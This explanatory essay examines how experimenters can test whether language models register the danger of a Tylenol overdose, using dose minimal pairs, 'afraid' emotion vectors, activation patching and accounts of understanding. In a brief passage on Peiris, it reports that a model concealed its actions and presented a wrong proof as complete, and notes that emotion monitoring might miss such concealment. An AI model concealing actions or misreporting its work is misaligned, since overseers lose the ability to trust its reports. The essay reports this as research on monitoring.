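| Moved into the 1,000 mg prompt | The model uses the "afraid" component | The model uses something else at the colon | The model uses nothing at the colon |
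|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | more warnings | more warnings | no change |
| "Afraid" component only | more warnings | no change | no change |
| Everything else | fewer warnings than with the whole activation | as many as with the whole activation | no change |
| Random change of the same size | no change | no change | no change |

In an invented example, a model urges medical help in 4% of replies at 1,000 mg and 96% at 8,000 mg. Moving the whole activation raises the rate from 4% to 70%, moving only the "afraid" component raises it to 24%, and a random change raises it to 5%. The "afraid" component accounts for (24 − 4) / (96 − 4), or about 22%, of the effect of the dose, and beats the random change by 19 percentage points. Shalev Merin's rule counts a value as used if it beats the random change by at least 10 points and the confidence interval is above zero. It counts a value as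 unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points, and leaves anything in between unresolved.

The reverse patch is also worth running. The experimenter puts the low-dose "afraid" component into the 8,000 mg prompt and checks whether the warnings become less common. If they don't, the model may still use the component, because "terrified", "alarmed" and similar vectors could carry some of the same information.

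Moving the whole activation also moves the copied digit, so an increase in warnings could mean only that the model now treats the dose as 8,000 mg. The wording of the reply can help show what the patch transferred. A warning about "8,000 mg" means that it transferred the number, while a reply that calls 1,000 mg an emergency means that it transferred the danger signal without the number. Patching between two safe doses, such as 1,000 and 3,000 mg, is another check, because it changes the digit but should not change the advice. In the capital-city experiment, patches between cities in the same country left the answer unchanged in 99% of cases.

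The experimenter can also use the step-count prompts to estimate the digit's trace and remove it from the "afraid" vector before using that vector. If the two overlap a lot, this also removes much of the "afraid" vector, and the test may miss real use. When Shalev Merin removed copies in a way that kept only 26% to 44% of a value's directions, the test detected use in only three of five small models, though all five used the value. The experimenter should report how much of the "afraid" vector is left.

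The colon may also be the wrong place to patch, because each token of the reply can draw directly on the dose in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B did something similar when it had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its steps. Shalev Merin replaced the activations at every layer for all five tokens between the equation for an intermediate result and the token before the answer. In pairs of problems with the same answer, this had the effect expected from a stored intermediate result in at most 0.3% of cases. Replacing the activations at one of the original digits had the expected effect in 88% to 90% of cases.

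If moving the whole activation at the colon doesn't change the advice, moving the "afraid" component there can't show whether the model uses that component to give advice. The next step would be to patch the activations at the words between the dose and the reply, such as "tylenol for my back pain", at several layers. Those words are the same in both prompts, so any effect must come from what the model has stored there about the dose.

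Nobody appears to have published this experiment on Claude or any other model. Hollowell lists steering with the Gemma vectors and removing them as future work. The closest study is *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a fear direction in a model that assesses building damage from images. It tested whether steering made the model better at distinguishing damaged buildings from undamaged ones or only more likely to report damage. Steering shifted the model's decision criterion, which is the amount of evidence it needs before reporting damage.

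If steering with the "afraid" vector makes warnings more common at both 1,000 and 8,000 mg, the vector can make the model more cautious, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to tell the doses apart. Patching tests this better because it changes "afraid" only by the amount that the change in dose produced. Anyone with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, where the dose curves have already appeared, could run the patching test.

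## Which claims about understanding the results can support

The statement "the model understands that 8,000 mg of Tylenol is dangerous" combines several claims. One pair of prompts can support the weakest claim, but no experiment can settle the strongest unless we define "understanding".

### Six claims from weak to strong

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence from published dose tests |
|---|---|---|
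| The drug's name alone doesn't determine the response | The response changes when only the dose changes | Strong, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several small open models |
| The size of the number alone doesn't determine it | The response stays level or falls when the same numbers count something harmless or protective | Partial, from a step count in three small models |
| It depends on quantity, unit and substance together | An interaction between amount and substance, and equal responses to 8000 mg and 8 g but not to 8000 micrograms | Partial for substance, none for unit |
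| It extends to new cases | The response changes correctly for invented drugs with stated limits and in new wordings | None |
| It guides the answer | Patching the internal response changes the advice | None |
| The model understands | Depends on the definition | Disputed |

The claims are ordered by how much they assert, but a stronger claim can be true of a model even when a weaker one is false. A crude reaction to large numbers could have a big effect on the advice, while a precise internal measure of danger could have none. Whether the response guides the answer is a separate question only for internal readouts, because an experimenter who measures the advice is already measuring the answer.

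Dose tests add most to other evidence about emotion vectors when they show that the response depends on the combination of amount and substance. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated several well-known analyses of model activations using static word vectors instead, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. For emotions, Barenholtz used 709 stories that another replication had produced with Anthropic's prompt, including its ban on naming the emotion. The average of a story's word vectors identified the right emotion from a set of twelve in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves words about arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages, which usually appear near it.

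Averaged word vectors can't produce the same result in a crossed dose test. If a prompt has n words and its vector is the average of theirs, changing 1000 to 8000 moves the projection onto a concept vector v of length 1 by

(e₈₀₀₀ − e₁₀₀₀) · v / n

where e₁₀₀₀ and e₈₀₀₀ are the word vectors for the two numbers. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the number counts milligrams of Tylenol or steps, so for prompts of equal length the interaction is exactly zero. Barenholtz accordingly names the graded scenarios of Sofroniew and colleagues, along with their steering results, as the likeliest places to find evidence about the model itself.

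An interaction could still come from a memorized phrase, so the claim about new cases needs its own test, with many cases. A model that passes 20 out of 20 new cases could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, because a model that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of passing 20 in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 cases without an error. Both figures assume that the cases are a random sample of those the claim covers, so the experimenter has to say which drugs, units and wordings it covers.

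### What a failed test shows

Suppose a model gives the same calm reply at 1,000 and 8,000 mg, in enough templates to exclude chance. This shows that its replies to those prompts don't depend on the dose as they should. For a user who has taken 8,000 mg, that is already a serious fault. It doesn't show that the model is matching keywords, because at least three other problems would produce the same result. A separate question, asked in a new conversation, can help to identify each:

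| Possible cause | Diagnostic question | Answer that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact about the dose | "What is the most Tylenol an adult should take in 24 hours?" | No limit, or one above 8,000 mg |
| It misreads the number or unit | "Which is more, 8000 mg or 4 g?" | 4 g |
| It can recognize the danger, but the chosen readout doesn't show it | "An adult has taken 8000 mg of Tylenol in the past 24 hours. Is that too much?" | Yes, with "no" to the same question about 1000 mg |

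Asking whether 8000 mg is too much draws attention to safety, which the original message didn't. A correct answer shows that the model can work out the danger when asked, but it may not have done so when given only the original message. To find out, the experimenter can go back to that message and examine something other than the written reply, such as token probabilities or activations.

A model can also state the limit correctly and fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and counted how often a model that had defined a concept correctly then answered questions about it incorrectly. The rate was high for every model, including GPT-4o. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to treat a correct statement of the 4,000 mg limit as evidence that the model will use it.

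Cognitive scientists describe such gaps by distinguishing competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student may perform badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect a language model of performing well without competence but too seldom consider that a competent model may perform badly. They describe three obstacles that can hide a model's competence.

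A model can do worse on a test because the task makes a demand irrelevant to the ability being tested. For example, it may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" but do worse when a prompt asks which sentence is better English. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) makes the same comparison and treats the probabilities as the measure of competence. In a test that varies a dose, asking for an urgency rating from 1 to 5 also requires the model to use the scale.

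Another obstacle is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat its internal processing as often as the experimenter chooses. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Similarly, a model that misjudges a dose when it has to reply immediately may get it right if it can reason first.

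The remaining obstacle is that one mechanism can interfere with another. In one small network trained on arithmetic, memorized answers continued to spoil the results after the network had learned a general method. Similarly, if a chatbot attaches the same medical warning to every drug question, the warning could hide the chatbot's sensitivity to the dose.

Any failure can be excused by saying that the conditions were not ideal. When models did worse on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, one team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while another blamed the counting that the scrambled version required. Researchers can test such an excuse by removing the obstacle and checking whether performance recovers. If a model still gives the same reply at both doses after the experimenter has supplied the limit, written both amounts in grams, allowed reasoning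 and tried other readouts, the failure is evidence against competence. A pass is evidence for competence to the extent that the controls rule out other ways of passing.

A single test gives only limited evidence for or against understanding, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. In *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, Grimaldi (2026) expects a system with a robust grasp of causes to show both sensitivity and invariance, and considers systematic departures from these stronger evidence of a weakness than any one wrong answer.

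### Whether the "afraid" vector represents fear

Even a dose test that passes every control doesn't establish what the "afraid" vector represents. The reading might rise with the danger because the model represents fear, or because it represents how serious the situation is.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises this problem for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 Anthropic model that the company had studied with emotion vectors. One hypothesis is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behavior. The other is that it represents features of the situation, such as how severe the constraints are, how likely monitoring is and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about fear would also pick up the features that frightening situations share.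 The vector would then be a projection, capturing only the part of the model's richer representation that corresponds to a human emotion word.

Some of Peiris's evidence is stronger than the rest. In Anthropic's experiments, vectors for negative emotions such as paranoia made the model stop and think before destructive actions, and so did a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait. A shift toward a cautious, risk-aware context would explain both. The evidence from another episode is weaker. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose while the model presented a wrong proof, which Peiris considers anomalous for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing. But a person who wrongly believes that a proof is finished also feels satisfied.

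Peiris doesn't discuss the Tylenol experiment, but the argument applies to it. Suppose the "afraid" vector is a mixture of a direction f for fear and a perpendicular direction s for severity:

v = αf + βs

If raising the dose changes the activation by Δ, the reading changes by

Δ · v = α(Δ · f) + β(Δ · s)

An overdose is more severe than a normal dose, so Δ · s is positive. If β is also positive, the reading rises even when the fear component hasn't changed (Δ · f = 0). A positive β is plausible because characters in stories about fear are usually in serious trouble. Testing more doses won't separate fear from severity, since both increase with the Tylenol dose.

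Separating them requires a pair in which fear changes but the stakes stay the same. One candidate is "Tonight I'm watching a film that viewers rate {X} out of 10 for scariness. How will I feel?", with X set to 2 and 9. A second pair can change the constraints without adding anything to be afraid of: "I'm playing a friendly game of chess and have {X} legal moves left. How will I feel?" Both messages end with a question about feelings because the measurement at the colon mostly reflects the upcoming reply.

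| What the "afraid" vector follows | Film, 2 → 9 | Chess, 9 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | up | same |
| Severity of constraints | same | up |
| Size of the number | up | down |

A mixture would rise in both pairs. The result is informative only if the experimenter lists the situational features in advance. Otherwise, a supporter of the situational hypothesis could explain a rise in the film pair by adding "watching something scary" to the list. Peiris similarly objects that supporters of the emotion hypothesis can assign a different emotion to each kind of misbehavior.

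Peiris proposes a different test for Mythos Preview: measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had already analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which find recurring directions in activations without starting from a list of human concepts. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while directions for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss the concealment. Sparse autoencoders could also show whether the directions that respond to a Tylenol overdose respond to frightening films too, or mainly to medical emergencies.

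The dispute over whether the vector follows fear or severity makes little difference to whether the model responds to meaning or to keywords. In either case, the model has to combine the number with the unit and the drug for the reading to rise because the dose is more dangerous. With good controls, a rising curve supports the claim that the model registers the danger, but leaves open whether it does so by representing an emotion.

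Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that their vectors probably still reflect some accidental features of the stories. Peiris quotes their similar caveat that the situations chosen to evoke each emotion may have "partially confounded" the vectors, but replies that better stories wouldn't solve the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion words will find whatever correlates with those words.

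By "functional emotions" the researchers mean patterns of behavior modeled on those of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, and they state that these don't imply any subjective experience. They also distinguish these patterns from human emotion, since Claude has no heartbeat or hormones and the same vectors respond to the user's emotions, a fictional character's and Claude's own. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. When the researchers trained a classifier to look for a lasting emotional state, it did well on their test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. No minimal-pair result can settle whether the model feels anything, because a system could distinguish 1,000 mg from 8,000 mg with or without experience.

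### Meaning and form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. To understand an expression, in their terms, is to recover that intent from it. Text contains only the expressions, which they call form, and not the intent, so in their view more text doesn't help.

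They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It knows no English but becomes very good at predicting how one islander replies to the other, then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages before. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has nothing useful to send. She supplied whatever meaning she found in the earlier replies.

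This argument includes a prediction and a definition, and dose tests affect them differently. The prediction is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Success with new drugs, new limits and new wordings would be evidence against this prediction, and systematic failure would be evidence for it. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice on such requests, so the prediction looks much weaker than in 2020.

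Minimal-pair results can't show whether a model meets Bender and Koller's definition. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning from text, and text reflects the danger of 8,000 mg well because labels and medical articles state the limit. They could accept every result in a dose test and still deny that the model connects "Tylenol" to actual tablets. Their argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They allow that photos paired with text, or examples labeled with the relation between two sentences, could supply some meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was further trained to act as an assistant, and prompting it can't show how much that training adds.

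### Understanding as reliable use

Other accounts identify understanding with what a system can do. Lupyan (2025) takes this position in *Large language models have learned to use language*: "What counts is use!" Lupyan's five-year-old can't diagram a sentence's grammar but is a highly competent speaker, so Lupyan argues that failing at such diagrams doesn't rule out competence in a language model either. Lupyan also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could all have mistaken parroting for competent language use. That is a weak argument against Bender and Koller, because they claim that readers supply meaning where there is none. A dose test is better evidence because its result doesn't depend on how meaningful a reply seems.

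*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding relative to a scope, which is a set of questions with a distribution that can reflect how common, important or difficult they are, and a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the scope if it answers those questions well enough. On this definition, minimal-pair results are direct evidence for or against understanding, but only of the scope the experimenter sampled. Pairs chosen to expose keyword matching are harder than ordinary questions, so a model could fail many of them and still do well across a scope made up mostly of routine questions. If overdose questions get a high weight because mistakes are dangerous, the same failures could mean that the model does not understand the scope.

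Some philosophers treat correct use as only a sign of understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) identifies understanding with a compact internal model that predicts well. Signs of understanding include explaining the underlying principle, solving hard new cases and answering what-if questions, whereas an agent without understanding fails erratically. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) also proposes what-if questions as a test.

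In a minimal-pair test, the model receives two separate messages and only the experimenter compares them, so the model never has to imagine an alternative, as it would to answer a what-if question. A what-if version would tell the model that someone took 8,000 mg and ask whether 1,000 mg would have been safe. On these accounts, passing an ordinary dose test is moderate evidence of understanding. A smooth pattern of errors near the limit would weaken that evidence less than errors scattered across the whole range of doses.

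### Understanding as internal mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, grade understanding by how a model produces its answers. They distinguish three levels, each of which has a counterpart in a dose test:

- **Conceptual understanding** means that one internal representation unites different descriptions of the same thing. A model would have this for overdoses if the same representation responded to 8000 mg, 8 g and 16 tablets of 500 mg.
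- **State-of-the-world understanding** means that the model connects such representations into facts and can update them as a situation changes. Here it would connect Tylenol with its limit and keep a running total as the user reports more tablets.
- **Principled understanding** means that the model has replaced a collection of memorized cases with a general procedure. The invented drug tests this, because the model has to compare an amount with a limit that it has never encountered for that drug.

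Their example of a concept is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was sensitive, responding to descriptions in several languages and to photos, and specific, reaching its highest values only for that bridge. It also had a causal role. When researchers amplified it and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Dose tests can check sensitivity with equivalent doses in different units, specificity with harmless quantities, and the causal role with patching. Minimal pairs therefore count for more under this account than under the others, provided the experimenter measures activations as well as answers. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition could agree with every measurement and still not call the result understanding.

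A model can be competent without solving a problem the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a general solution just because it differs from the human one. A model that compared numbers and units separately could still be competent with doses if its method worked across the whole range. A memorized table of doses wouldn't show competence, because it would fail on drugs that weren't in the table.

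Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a model can have both a sophisticated mechanism and a shortcut for the same task. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose legal moves. Near the end of a game it seemed to rely on that representation less, perhaps because simpler rules were enough when few empty squares were left. A chatbot might likewise compare the amount with the limit for an invented drug but fall back on a memorized warning for "8000 mg of Tylenol". Success with the invented drug would show that the model has a general procedure, but finding out whether the model uses it for Tylenol would take a separate patching experiment on the Tylenol prompts.
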